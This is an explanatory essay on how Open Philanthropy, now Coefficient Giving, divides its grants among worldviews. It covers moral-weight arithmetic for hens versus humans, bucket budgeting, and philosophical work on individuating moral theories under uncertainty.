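# How philanthropic worldviews are told apart, and why AI risk and biosecurity share a catastrophic-risk budget

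## How Open Philanthropy came to divide its money by worldview

Coefficient Giving is a philanthropic funder that researches causes, picks grants and advises wealthy donors on where to give. It was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025. Most of the money it has directed came from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who give through the foundation Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving says in *Who We Are* that it acts as "outsourced foundation staff" for Good Ventures.

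In 2011, Tuna and Moskovitz were launching Good Ventures and wanted advice, so they met GiveWell, a research organisation that looks for the most effective charities. The meeting led to a joint project, GiveWell Labs, which could look into any cause in any country if it seemed promising enough, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*. GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and separated fully from GiveWell in 2017.

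In November 2026 Coefficient Giving said it had directed over $8 billion since 2014, across more than 6,000 grants. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), it directed over $1 billion in 2025, of which over $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported that it was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, told him that spending that year was already more than twice the previous year's. Taken literally, that would put it past $2 billion before the autumn.

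Billions of dollars remain to be given away. Forbes India's *Change agents* put Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion and Good Ventures' assets at roughly another $10 billion. When it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) said the couple had committed to spending down the vast majority of their wealth in their lifetimes.

The organisation has to divide its money among causes that have little in common: malaria nets, campaigns to get hens out of cages, defences against engineered pandemics and research on making AI systems safe. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) announced new money that brings the organisation's commitments to GiveWell's recommendations to $4.5 billion over three years. A donor who thinks preventing human extinction matters more than anything else might regard that as a serious misallocation,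 while one who distrusts speculation about extinction might think it the best thing the organisation has ever done.

### Questions that evidence may never settle

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy and its former chief executive, described this difficulty in *Worldview Diversification* (2016). He wrote that Open Philanthropy in principle compares many possible grants and chooses the best, but that many of the comparisons depend on questions nobody knows how to answer.

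His clearest example compares malaria nets with campaigns to get companies to stop caging hens. GiveWell estimated at the time that its top charity, which distributes the nets, could save a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that the campaigns could spare over 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen's life is 25% better for two years, a dollar buys the equivalent of 200 × 2 × 0.25 = 100 hen-years, or one for every cent. If a year of a hen's life matters as much as a year of a human's, the campaigns do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the nets. If a human counts for 10 to 100 times as much as a hen, the campaigns do 100 to 1,000 times as much good, and if hens do not matter morally, the campaigns do no good.

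The two uses of money do about equal good only if the true moral weight of a hen relative to a human falls in one narrow range, which Karnofsky thought unlikely. Better data on hens would improve the estimate of what a campaign achieves, but would not settle how much a hen's suffering counts.

The long-term future raises a similar problem. If most of the good a funder can do comes through its effects on future generations, then perhaps reducing the risk of global catastrophe matters overwhelmingly, or perhaps faster science or better government does. The distant future is so hard to predict that Karnofsky saw no good way to weigh any of these against well-tested ways of helping the global poor.

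He used the word "worldview" for what divides the people who answer such questions differently. A worldview in this sense is a set of "highly debatable (and perhaps impossible to evaluate) beliefs" that point towards one kind of giving over others. Uncertainty between worldviews mixes three ingredients:

- Empirical uncertainty is about facts, such as how much a campaign or a medicine achieves.
- Normative uncertainty is about morality, such as how much the welfare of a chicken counts.
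- Methodological uncertainty is about how to reason, and includes the question of how far to trust a calculation whose inputs are mostly guesses.

The ingredients of a worldview are hard to separate. Someone who declines to give money to reduce risks from AI may doubt that the danger is real. She may accept the danger but care much less about future people than about people alive today. Or she may have no settled opinion on either point, but distrust any argument that leads from speculation about the far future to an unusual conclusion. She may not know which of these reasons led her to decline.

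### Why not back the best guess?

Karnofsky seriously considered responding to this uncertainty by putting all the money behind the worldview that looked best. Open Philanthropy aims to be risk neutral, which means that it tries to maximise the expected good it does and accepts a high chance of achieving nothing. Investors diversify because bankruptcy is especially bad for them, but a philanthropist who backs the wrong cause suffers no comparable harm. And if one worldview would be 10,000 times better than the rest should it prove correct, it is the best bet even if it has only a 1% chance of being correct.

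His main reply was that funding a single field has diminishing returns. He thought tens of millions of dollars a year could fund the best opportunities in a field such as farm animal welfare or AI risk. He guessed that beyond that point, ten times the money would do only about twice the good.

Spreading money across worldviews can do more good than giving it all to the best one, even if that one is five times as good as any other. Suppose there are ten worldviews and enough money to fund each to the point of diminishing returns. At that level of funding, the best worldview yields five units of good and the other nine yield one each, so spreading the money produces 5 + 9 = 14 units. Putting it all into the best worldview gives that worldview ten times the funding but only doubles its yield, to 10 units.

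But if the best worldview is N times as good as each of the others, the same arithmetic gives 2N for concentrating and N + 9 for spreading, so concentrating wins when N is greater than 9. In the hen example, the gaps ranged from a factor of 100 to a factor of 10,000. Karnofsky conceded that a difference of orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns. He nevertheless held that the plausible worldviews are roughly similar in expected value, once one allows for doubts about expected-value modelling itself. The case for spreading relies heavily on this intuition, which he said he found difficult to model formally.

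The guess about returns is also out of date. It covered roughly the decade after 2016, and in March 2026 Coefficient Giving reported that its funding still fell well short of the opportunities across its focus areas. It now seems to take more money than it did then to reach the point where extra funding does little good.

Karnofsky's second argument needs no common scale. Treat the worldviews as people with different values, and ask what they would agree to before knowing which of them will end up rich. They might well agree that whoever gets the fortune should put some of it into each person's favourite cause, up to the point where returns fall away. On the ten-for-two guess this costs the lucky one only half of the good she could have done by her own standards, while everyone else gains enormously. (The idea is a relative of John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", as Karnofsky acknowledged, though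 the set-up differs.)

There are also practical reasons to divide money by worldview. A funder that works in many fields has experienced staff in place if it later changes its mind about which worldview is best, and it is useful to donors who disagree with one another. It can also learn from its own record, which is hard when every grant is a long shot of the same type.

Karnofsky called the general policy "worldview diversification". It requires only that every highly plausible worldview receive significant resources, and he did not say how much each should get. He did not think that someone giving $100 a year, or even $100,000, should diversify in this way, since such sums do not run into diminishing returns.

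### One metric or several buckets

In 2016 Open Philanthropy could be vague about how it divided its money because it had enough for every grant its staff approved. They compared grants very roughly with the benchmark of giving cash to poor people, and approved those that looked strong by the standards of their own field. But the organisation expected its giving to grow a great deal, and in 2018 it set out two ways of dividing a larger sum.

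Under what Open Philanthropy called the default approach, a funder picks a common unit, such as lives improved per dollar, adjusted for how much each life improves. It estimates how every possible grant would score, then funds the best ones. The funder accounts for moral disagreement by assigning probabilities to different views. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a chicken counts for 1% as much as a human and a 50% chance that it counts for nothing, which gives a chicken an expected weight of 0.5%. Helping 300,000 chickens is then worth as much as helping 1,500 people, so the funder would choose it over a grant that helps 1,000 people equally well. If the first grant helped only 100,000 chickens, it would be worth as much as helping 500 people, and the funder would choose the grant that helps people.

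The default approach is attractive because every grant competes with every other, but Open Philanthropy thought this was also the problem with it. With gaps as wide as those in the hen example, one worldview would probably get nearly all the money. The organisation also doubted, among other things, that the worldviews shared a unit for comparing grants.

The alternative is to divide the money before comparing any grants. Each portion, which Open Philanthropy called a bucket, has its own criteria, usually those of one worldview, and funds whichever causes best meet them. Within a bucket, the default approach still applies, so grants are compared on one metric and the best ones are funded. Grants in different buckets are not compared this way, and the size of each bucket depends on broader judgements, including how plausible its worldview seems and how much would be at stake if that worldview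 were right.

A funder also has to decide when to stop spending, and it can do this by comparing each new proposal with its "last dollar", the least valuable grant it expects to make with the money it has. Suppose a funder expects to make grants worth 10, 8 and 5 units of good per dollar before its money runs out, so its last dollar is worth 5. It should fund a new proposal worth 6, because that does more good than the grant it would displace, but it should turn down one worth 4 and keep the money for something better.

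The default approach compares every grant with a single last dollar for the whole organisation. In 2018 Open Philanthropy dropped this approach and said it would compare a grant only with the last dollar in the same bucket. A proposal to reduce pandemic risk would have to beat the weakest grant the organisation expected to make for the sake of the long-term future, but it would not compete with malaria nets or cage-free campaigns.

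Open Philanthropy changed who made the decisions as well as the standard for making them. Staff who looked across all causes would recommend how much each bucket should hold, and specialists would choose the grants within their own fields. The donors behind Good Ventures still made the final decision on how to divide money between buckets.

### The three worldviews of 2018

Open Philanthropy reached its main list by asking two questions. Should a funder judge its grants mainly by their effect on the very long run? And do animals carry serious moral weight? The answers gave it three worldviews to fund:

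- The long-termist worldview judges grants by how much they improve civilisation's long-run prospects. Reducing risks from advanced AI is an example of a cause that it favours.
- The near-termist, human-centric worldview looks at the good done for people within roughly the next 50 years, and in effect gives animals no weight. It favours work such as preventing malaria.
- The near-termist, animal-inclusive worldview keeps the same short horizon but gives most relevant animals at least 1% of a human's moral weight. Its leading cause is the welfare of farm animals.

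The two yes-or-no questions make four combinations. Open Philanthropy considered all four, then treated the two long-termist ones as almost the same because it believed a single measure of civilisation's prospects would serve both. Some of the buckets it proposed did not match any worldview. It planned to set aside money for scientific research and policy work because of the skills and contacts these would bring, and about a tenth of the total for "straightforward charity", meaning help for the less fortunate that needs no unusual argument to justify it.

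Open Philanthropy kept its policy of allocating resources across multiple worldviews when it renamed itself Coefficient Giving. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) lists the policy among the principles that stayed the same, even as the organisation's programmes became funds that outside donors can join. In *worldview diversification*, which explains its current approach, Coefficient Giving says that it generally allocates by how credible it finds each worldview, and accepts that it will therefore fail to maximise impact by any single standard.

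The buckets may be less separate than this suggests. In his March 2026 letter, Berger described a habit of trying to equalise the value of an extra dollar "within and sometimes across cause areas", which is the logic of the default approach. He also acknowledged that Coefficient Giving still faced some "zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds".

Those decisions make it important where the boundaries between worldviews lie. AI risk and pandemics both fall under the long-termist heading, so a proposal in one field can lose funding to a stronger proposal in the other, but not directly to a cage-free campaign, however good the campaign is. Different boundaries would change which proposals compete, and quite possibly which ones get funded, without any change in what the grants themselves achieve. Open Philanthropy's staff proposed the boundaries, and Tuna and Moskovitz made the final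 decisions about the money, but it is much less clear what principle they used to draw them.

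## What makes two sets of beliefs count as separate worldviews

In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave four objections to ranking every grant on one metric, and applied them to two disagreements, over whether animals count and how much the long-term future matters. It thought all four objections held for both, and took this as a reason to divide its money into separate buckets. It gave no rule for deciding when two sets of beliefs differ enough to need their own buckets, but in effect the objections served as its tests.

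### Four objections to a single metric

Some disagreements are about what is valuable, and the two sides may have no common unit for measuring it. A funder who is unsure whether chickens matter can reach opposite conclusions from the same doubts, depending on the unit she starts with. If she counts in human lives improved, even a modest chance that chickens matter gives them a good deal of weight. If she counts in chicken lives improved, a modest chance that a human matters astronomically more gives humans nearly all the weight. Open Philanthropy found it more natural to count in human lives but had no clear principle for choosing that unit.

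The same problem arises between moral theories that have nothing to do with animals. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) compares total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being, with average utilitarianism, which ranks them by well-being per person. In a world of eight billion people, giving one person eight more units of well-being raises the total by eight and the average by a billionth. If a unit of the average is worth the same as a unit of the total, the average view will have almost no influence on most choices. Any exchange rate other than one-to-one looks arbitrary, and no rate follows from either theory.

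Open Philanthropy thought the long-term future raised a similar difficulty. People disagree about how to weigh the existence of a vast, flourishing civilisation against better lives for a moderate number of people who will exist anyway. If this is a disagreement between two moral views, it is unclear what could determine the exchange rate between them.

Open Philanthropy also objected to the method of the default approach. Someone may give chickens no weight because she distrusts estimates of moral weight that rest mostly on ignorance, and prefers conventional opinion. Under the default approach, the funder turns her distrust into a probability and puts it into an estimate of exactly the kind she distrusts, which Open Philanthropy considered question-begging. The default approach also overrides distrust of speculation about the far future. Open Philanthropy took seriously the idea that preventing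 extinction is worth a trillion times more than a count of lives saved today would imply. If a sceptic is 99% sure that this is a mistake, the remaining 1% still makes preventing extinction ten billion times more important, so her scepticism makes no practical difference.

Open Philanthropy had a practical objection to putting nearly all its money into one worldview. It wanted to become the organisation that donors of every kind turned to for advice, and thought this would be much less likely if it funded only animal causes, which were tiny fields with their own peculiarities. If it funded only long-term causes, most of the effects would be impossible to observe or would matter only in very unlikely events.

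Its last objection was an intuition it called the "outlier opportunities" principle. Under this principle, a funder should take an opportunity to do an unusually large amount of good by the standards of one plausible worldview if it gives up only a modest and ordinary amount of good by the standards of another.

Open Philanthropy illustrated the principle with a funder dividing $100 million between cage-free campaigns and GiveWell's top charities. The campaigns improve 1,000 chicken life-years per dollar, and the charities improve one human life-year for every $500. If a chicken life-year is worth 0.5% of a human one, each dollar spent on the campaigns does as much good as improving 5 human life-years. That makes the campaigns 2,500 times as cost-effective as the charities, so they get the full $100 million.

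Then the funder hears of a promising treatment for a rare disease. For $1 million it would improve 2 million human life-years, and nobody else will pay for it. At 2 life-years per dollar, it is 1,000 times better than the usual charities but only 40% as good as the campaigns. A funder who ranks everything on one metric has to turn it down. Open Philanthropy thought there was a strong intuitive case for paying, which is understandable, since the treatment would use 1% of the budget and leave the other 99% for the campaigns.

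Not all of these objections help a funder decide where to draw a boundary. The lack of a shared unit and the question-begging metric are problems with a particular pair of views, so they at least suggest where a boundary might go. The practical objection applies to any concentrated bet, including spending everything on malaria nets, and a funder could address it in that case by dividing the money among continents.

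The outlier principle applies only once someone has decided which sets of beliefs count as separate worldviews. Suppose the rare-disease treatment were 40% as good as malaria nets. Even if it were the best opportunity in the history of rare diseases, the principle would give no reason to fund it, because the treatment and the nets belong to the same worldview. Open Philanthropy also suggested that the first money spent under a worldview might often count as an outlier opportunity, since it pays for staff, a search and the very best grants. If so, almost any set of beliefs would qualify for a small budget once someone called it a worldview.

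### From four combinations to three worldviews

The list has three worldviews rather than four because Open Philanthropy merged the two long-termist ones. It thought one metric would serve both, namely the odds that civilisation one day reaches "a highly enlightened, empowered, and robust state".

None of the four objections supports this merger. If people who disagree about whether animals count have no common unit for judging the next 50 years, they have none for judging the next million. The reason for the merger is that their disagreement no longer seems to affect which grants look best. Open Philanthropy therefore separated worldviews that it could not compare, but used a different test to combine them, which was whether they would spend the money in the same way.

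The metric depends heavily on what "enlightened" means. If a civilisation survived, grew rich and built factory farms on every planet it settled, someone with human-centric values might call this a triumph, while someone who gives moral weight to animals might think extinction would have been better. If an enlightened civilisation must treat animals well, the metric includes a goal that the first person does not share; otherwise, it leaves out most of what the second person cares about. The merger works well enough for grants that both of them want, such as those to prevent a pandemic that could end civilisation, but it would work less well for a grant that affects how a surviving civilisation treats animals.

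The three remaining worldviews also contain plenty of disagreement. According to Open Philanthropy, a near-termist might keep to the 50-year horizon, or might also count future generations but cap their number at 10 to 100 times today's population. Animal-inclusive donors may agree about cows but disagree about chickens or fish.

Long-termists can differ even more. According to Open Philanthropy, most of them think it matters a good deal that happy people come to exist who otherwise would not. But someone can reach long-termist conclusions without that belief, for instance because she wants to prevent an enormous future filled with suffering. She shares a bucket with the others even though she might care much less than they do about making sure civilisation lasts.

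Open Philanthropy admitted that its divisions were crude simplifications, but defended them by saying that in practice most people fall into one camp or the other on each question. This may well be true of the people it had in mind, but Open Philanthropy offered no evidence for it, and a tendency to form two camps is not among its four objections.

### Which doubts became worldviews

A person might give chickens no weight because she thinks people have special obligations to other humans, because she distrusts the methods for estimating a chicken's moral weight, or because she believes chickens are not conscious. Open Philanthropy let the first two reasons support a separate human-centric worldview, but not the third. It thought that no existing evidence could justify high confidence that animals lack consciousness, and that a funder should therefore assign a probability to their being conscious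 and use the default approach.

This has a sensible rationale. Whether chickens are conscious looks like a factual question, and two people who disagree about it may agree on how much a conscious chicken would matter. They would then already be measuring value in the same unit, and would only need to agree on the probability that chickens are conscious.

But the available probabilities were not purely factual. Open Philanthropy had published a report on which beings matter morally, and its author gave probabilities that various species have a kind of consciousness he intuitively cares about. Ignorance was one of the main inputs to these probabilities, and he was not comfortable publishing even his roughest guesses at moral weights. Anyone who distrusts moral weights because they rest on ignorance has the same reason to distrust the probabilities. A donor's disbelief that chickens are conscious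 is therefore represented as a probability, while distrust of all estimates on the question is treated as a separate worldview.

The methodological case for near-termism is also partly factual. One reason to distrust speculation about the distant future is that its track record seems very poor, and Open Philanthropy was examining whether that was true. A good enough history of forecasting could settle some of the disagreement between these two worldviews.

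MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, argue that moral doubts need no special treatment, at least when the theories involved have a common scale of value. They point out that people use probabilities for questions of biology, history and even mathematics. The thousandth digit of π is fixed, but someone who has not worked it out should still be willing to pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it is a 7. If they are right about moral questions, Open Philanthropy should have handled moral weights exactly as it handled consciousness, and the boundary between its two near-termist worldviews would lose much of its support. Open Philanthropy could reply that the worldviews have no common scale, but its case for separating them would then depend on that claim.

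Open Philanthropy also considered treating "sequence" and "cluster" thinking separately, but did not make this disagreement about method a boundary between worldviews. A sequence thinker follows one chain of reasoning, making a best guess at each step, and acts on the conclusion. A cluster thinker looks at a decision from many angles and limits how much any one of them can influence her. The objection about question-begging seems to apply directly to this dispute, since a sequence thinker would want to settle it with an expected-value calculation and a cluster thinker would not let one calculation decide. Even so, Open Philanthropy's only explanation for leaving it out was its best guess that the divisions it had chosen raised the most serious problems.

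Open Philanthropy may have had little choice but to leave cluster thinking without a bucket of its own, since the case for having several buckets already relied on it. When Karnofsky explained in 2016 why he thought the plausible worldviews were roughly equal in expected value, he said that his reasoning was probably something like cluster thinking.

### Buckets with no worldview behind them

Open Philanthropy expected to recommend at least $50 million a year each for scientific research and policy work for roughly the next five years. No worldview required either sum. A varied science programme would attract leading scientists as advisers and teach the staff to recognise important research, which would be useful under any worldview. In policy, the organisation thought a funder had to spend about $20 million a year on some causes to attract the best staff and grantees. It was inclined to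 keep funding criminal justice reform partly because results there would come soon enough to learn from. These reasons are versions of the practical objection, applied to fields instead of beliefs.

Open Philanthropy admitted that it had no very satisfying explanation of why the "straightforward charity" bucket mattered. One suggestion was that such giving is a costly and therefore credible sign of good values. Most of the board did not share that reasoning but agreed with the allocation. They would probably have accepted that without it they would worry more about deceiving themselves. An allocation below 1% seemed clearly too small, and one above 50% seemed clearly too large if much better opportunities existed elsewhere. Open Philanthropy would add money to the bucket only if the other buckets together gave less than 10% to such work.

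It did not think the near-termist, human-centric worldview could serve this purpose. Someone who tries to do as much good as possible for people alive today may make very unconventional grants, perhaps including some to prevent global catastrophes.

By "worldview", Open Philanthropy meant a debatable set of beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. Distrust of exotic reasoning, combined with a fear of fooling oneself, fits that definition, and at one point Open Philanthropy called straightforward charity a worldview. It is hard to see why suspicion of speculative arguments should help define the near-termist worldview in one place but only justify a minimum allocation in another.

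### Values or causes?

These inconsistencies come from two different reasons for spreading money, both of which Karnofsky gave in 2016. One is that people with different values may have no common unit for measuring good. The other is that a field can absorb only so much money before extra funding stops doing much good. He described the two reasons as in some sense opposites, and they suggest different boundaries between worldviews.

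If funders divide their money into buckets because they have no common unit for measuring value, each system of values should have its own bucket. AI safety research and efforts to prevent war between great powers can then share a bucket, even if the work is very different, as long as the funder values them for the same reason. If funders use buckets because of diminishing returns, each cause should have its own, even when the funder values several causes for the same reason.

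Karnofsky estimated diminishing returns for causes such as farm animal welfare and AI risk, then applied that estimate to ten worldviews. This works if each worldview recommends only one cause. But if a worldview recommends ten equally promising causes, ten times the money can do ten times the good, because the funder can pay for the other nine. So the more causes a worldview recommends, the weaker the argument from diminishing returns for funding any other worldview. Karnofsky also noted that cash transfers to the global poor show little sign of diminishing returns, so a human-centric funder would have a use for almost any sum.

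A funder can respond to diminishing returns without dividing her budget into separate buckets. Suppose she ranks all grants on one metric and finds that the next dollar would do 4 units of good in AI safety and 5 in pandemic prevention. She funds pandemic prevention until its returns fall to 4, then starts funding AI safety too. Separate buckets need a further reason, such as a metric that begs the question or the lack of a common unit.

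But a funder that accepts that worldviews lack a common unit has to give up some comparisons that Open Philanthropy wanted to make. In one of its examples, a funder has 80% credence in one worldview and 20% in another, whose best grants would be 1,000 times as good if it were correct. Open Philanthropy saw this as an argument for giving the less likely worldview more money, because more is at stake. However, "1,000 times as good" only makes sense if the worldviews have a common unit. Open Philanthropy recognised this difficulty, and said that it was unclear where, and to what extent, values lack a common unit and that it would probably settle on a compromise.

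The two reasons could work together in Karnofsky's argument from the veil of ignorance. Values would determine who the parties to the agreement are, and diminishing returns would help determine how much each receives. This seems coherent, but it means that a single cause can fall under more than one worldview. Open Philanthropy thought that a large enough reduction in catastrophic risk could be worth funding for its benefits to people alive today. A near-termist and a long-termist might then both want to fund the same pandemic programme, for different reasons and up to different amounts.

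### How philosophers count moral theories

Philosophers who study moral uncertainty face a version of the same difficulty, which they call the problem of theory-individuation. It is most acute for My Favourite Theory, the view that people should act in ways permitted by the moral theory they find most probable.

*Moral Uncertainty* illustrates the problem with Sophie, who must decide whether to kill one person to save ten. She has a 60% credence in utilitarianism, which tells her to kill, and a 40% credence in a theory that forbids it. If she follows her favourite theory, the one she has most credence in, she should kill. Then she learns that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions, and gives each 30%. The theory that forbids killing is now her favourite at 40%, so she should not kill. Both versions of utilitarianism still tell her to kill, so her answer has changed only because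 the theory was divided more finely.

To avoid this, a follower of My Favourite Theory needs a rule for when two theories count as one. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman proposed in 2014 that two theories are versions of the same theory only if you are certain you will never face a choice where they differ on what you should do. This rule removes the arbitrariness, but it divides theories very finely.

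*Moral Uncertainty* uses the case of Tracy to show why that matters. Tracy is 98% sure of prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off, and 2% sure of utilitarianism. She is unsure exactly how much more such benefits matter, so she divides the 98% among 98 versions of prioritarianism, at 1% each. These versions differ in a few rare cases, so they count as separate theories under the rule. She has to choose between a larger total benefit that is distributed unequally and a slightly smaller one that is distributed equally. All 98 versions favour the equal distribution, but utilitarianism, at 2%, is her favourite single theory. Under My Favourite Theory, she should therefore choose the larger, unequal benefit, even though she is 98% sure that this is wrong.

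Gustafsson replies that the example must rest on one of two assumptions. One is that people should do whatever is most likely to be right, but that principle can lead someone to make a series of choices that leaves her worse off by her own standards. The other is that the versions of prioritarianism belong together. If they do, there must be a non-arbitrary way to group theories, which a follower of My Favourite Theory can adopt. This reply is fair, but it does not identify the better way to group theories.

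Gustafsson has since abandoned My Favourite Theory for another reason. Suppose you find two theories equally likely and are about to read an argument that will raise one of them to 60%, though you don't know which. Afterwards you will choose between a safe option, worth 4 according to either theory, and a bold option, worth 5 according to the theory you then favour and 1 according to the other. Under My Favourite Theory, you would choose the bold option. But whichever theory is true, there is only a 60% chance that you will favour it after reading the argument, so the bold option has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, compared with 4 for the safe one. The policy of following your favourite theory is therefore worse according to both theories, and this conclusion doesn't require comparing them.

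He shows that the same problem affects several other methods that don't compare theories. One of them rescales each theory's values so that they vary by the same amount. Open Philanthropy had listed a rule of this type as a possible way to divide money.

### Which criteria would help a funder

Gustafsson and Torpman's rule would be impractical for a funder, because an organisation that makes thousands of grants over several decades can hardly be certain that two views will never disagree about any of them. A view that gives chickens 1% of a human's moral weight and one that gives them 2% would need separate buckets, each with its own staff. Open Philanthropy merged the long-termist views under a looser version of the rule, in which two views belong together if they mostly recommend the same grants. This version is much more practical, but whether two views belong together can change as new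 grants become available.

A funder could instead choose the option most likely to be right, which doesn't require counting theories. *Moral Uncertainty* calls this rule My Favourite Option. It gives sensible answers for Sophie and Tracy, however finely they divide their theories, but it rules out compromise. In another case, Susan thinks there is a 50% chance that the welfare of chimpanzees matters. Two of her options are each right on one view of chimpanzees and extremely wrong on the other. The book argues that she should take a third option, which is slightly wrong on both views. My Favourite Option forbids this because the third option has no chance of being right. A divided budget is a similar compromise, since someone sure of any one worldview would think it a mistake to fund the others.

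The most useful criterion is probably whether views share enough to have a common unit. In *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, Tarsney proposes looking for classes of moral theories whose common principles are strong enough to make comparison possible. Gustafsson describes a version of My Favourite Theory, also due to Tarsney, that follows the most plausible class instead of the most plausible single theory. A funder applying this criterion would compare grants on one metric wherever views have a common unit, and use separate buckets only where they do not. People who disagree about whether chickens are conscious would share a bucket, as would people who give chickens weights of 1% and 2%.

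*Moral Uncertainty* objects that Tracy's problem returns if her versions of prioritarianism have no common unit, because each version then forms its own class. The objection is serious for someone who must follow a single class, but a funder can divide its money. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, by Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, discusses giving each charity a share proportional to one's credence in the theories that recommend it. Philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way, although the academic literature had offered the practice little support. Under this rule, Tracy would give 98% to the charities that prioritarians favour, whether she counted one version or 98. If she instead split her money equally between worldviews, that share would depend on how many versions she counted as separate worldviews. Open Philanthropy called an equal split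 "blunt and unprincipled".

The drawback is that a common unit may be too easy to find. Suppose that one theory values only pleasure and another only beauty. Someone who also takes seriously a theory that values both, with a definite rate of exchange between them, might use it to compare the other two. If enough theories link others in this way, nearly every view falls into one class, and the funder returns to the default approach.

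Bargaining models do not avoid the problem, because someone must decide who the parties are before they can negotiate. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves (2023), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat a decision as a negotiation between parts of a person, each committed to a different moral theory. Open Philanthropy similarly imagined worldviews making deals with one another. But dividing the parties by moral theory leaves out differences such as a distrust of speculative arguments, which is not a moral theory.

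A workable rule for a funder would combine the test Open Philanthropy used to separate views with the one it used to merge them. Two views would need separate buckets only if they had no common unit and would lead to different spending. This rule fits the merger of the long-termist views, as long as those views support the same grants, and the decision to handle uncertainty about animal consciousness with probabilities. It does not explain why Open Philanthropy's list omitted cluster thinking or included scientific research. It would also raise the question, which the list did not address, of whether long-termists who mainly want to prevent vast future suffering should have their own budget.

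## How the animal-inclusive view got its own budget

Farm animal welfare got its own budget largely because helping hens cost far less than helping people. By Karnofsky's 2016 figures, malaria nets saved a year of human life for about $100, and cage-free campaigns bought the equivalent of a year of a hen's life for about a cent. The campaigns are therefore the better buy unless a hen counts for less than one ten-thousandth as much as a human.

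That threshold is very low. Suppose a donor is 99% sure that hens do not matter, and thinks there is a 1% chance that a hen counts for 1% as much as a human. Her expected moral weight for a hen is 1% of 1%, or one ten-thousandth, so she should be indifferent between nets and campaigns. If she raises that chance to 2%, she should give to the campaigns until they have no good use for more money.

Better cost estimates would not help much. Karnofsky accepted that an estimated gap this large probably exceeds the true one, though he could not say by how much. Even if the campaigns cost a hundred times what he thought, they would still be as cost-effective as the nets for anyone who gives a hen 1% of a human's moral weight, the bottom of the range that Open Philanthropy called animal-inclusive.

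Open Philanthropy's 2018 example gave a chicken an expected weight of 0.5%. At that weight and the 2016 prices, the campaigns would have bought the equivalent of a year of human life for $2, compared with $100 for the nets. Open Philanthropy thought that a credence of just over 10% in the animal-inclusive view would probably lead to a great deal of money going to animals. A near-termist who ranks all her grants on one metric can end up giving most of her budget to chickens while still unsure whether they matter.

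Karnofsky disliked this result. He later said he would be uncomfortable if Open Philanthropy declared a value for chickens relative to humans and then spent all its money on farm animals.

### Humans or chickens as the fixed unit

The figure of 0.5% depends on the choice to hold the value of a human fixed and measure a chicken's value against it, which Open Philanthropy called comparison method A. Improving a human life is worth 1 on both views, while improving a chicken's life is worth 0.01 on the animal-inclusive view and 0 on the human-centric one. With equal credence in each view, the average for a chicken is 0.005, or 0.5% of the value for a human.

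Method B holds the value of a chicken fixed instead. A human is worth at most 100 chickens on the animal-inclusive view and an astronomical number, say a billion, on the human-centric view. The average is about 500 million chickens per human, so helping 1,000 people is worth helping 500 billion chickens. That far exceeds the value of a grant that helps 300,000 chickens, which would win under method A. Cutting the credence in the human-centric view to 10% changes little, since a human is still worth about 100 million chickens.

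The donor's beliefs are the same in both calculations. She has the same credence in the same two views, and each view taken alone ranks the grants in the same order whichever unit she uses. But under method A the views agree about people, and the animal-inclusive view finds a lot of extra value in chickens, so the expensive mistake would be to neglect chickens. Under method B they agree about chickens, and the human-centric view finds an enormous amount of extra value in people, so the expensive mistake would be to neglect people. (Strictly, a view on which chickens count for nothing makes a human worth infinitely many chickens. Under method B, any credence in it at all would then settle the question.)

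Karnofsky found method A more intuitive because it implies that the world as a whole has more value at stake under the animal-inclusive view. This fits the way people usually come to care about chickens, since they rarely conclude that humans matter less than they had thought. But an intuition about which unit to use is a weak basis for allocating hundreds of millions of dollars. With separate buckets, the funder can approve a grant without a unit that covers both hens and people. It still has to choose a unit when it decides how big to make the buckets, at least if it wants to give more to the view with more at stake, because method A favours the animals and method B favours the people.

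### Long-termists who count animals

Open Philanthropy merged the two long-termist worldviews because it thought the best opportunities to improve civilisation's long-run prospects were strong whatever weight one gives to animals.

A toy example shows when this holds. Suppose that a surviving civilisation would be worth 100 units to the people in it. If it keeps factory farming, the animals' suffering takes away 80 units, and there is a 50% chance of that. The chance that civilisation survives is 90%. A funder can pay for one of two grants:

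- The survival grant raises the chance that civilisation survives by one percentage point.
- The farming grant has no effect on survival, but raises by one percentage point the chance that a surviving civilisation gives up factory farming.

A human-centric long-termist values the survival grant at 1 unit and the farming grant at zero. An animal-inclusive long-termist expects a surviving civilisation to be worth 100 − 0.5 × 80 = 60 units, so she values the survival grant at 0.6. She values the farming grant at 0.9 × 0.01 × 80 = 0.72, so she prefers the farming grant.

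If the harm to animals were below about 71 units, she would prefer the survival grant, like the other long-termist. Above 200, she would expect the future to be bad on balance and would not want the survival grant at all. So the merger is safe only if the harm to animals is modest compared with the good of survival, or if nobody can find grants of the second kind.

In 2018 the merger probably had little downside. The long-term causes Open Philanthropy was considering were AI risk, pandemics, war between major powers and the quality of high-stakes decisions, and most people who care about either humans or animals would want to fund those. But its staff later became interested in whether digital minds could matter morally, a question on which long-termists with different views of who counts would spend differently.

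### Two bars in one portfolio

After Open Philanthropy divided its leadership in 2021, farm animal welfare sat in the Global Health and Wellbeing portfolio with malaria and other work for people alive today, but it did not have to compete with that work. Emily Oehlsen, who led the portfolio's grantmaking, explained in 2023 that animal grants and human grants each had their own rough "bar". Staff tried to equalise the value of the last dollar within each area, and used something closer to worldview diversification to divide money between the two areas. They could use their models to compare hens with people directly, but had not tested whether the models were consistent enough for that.

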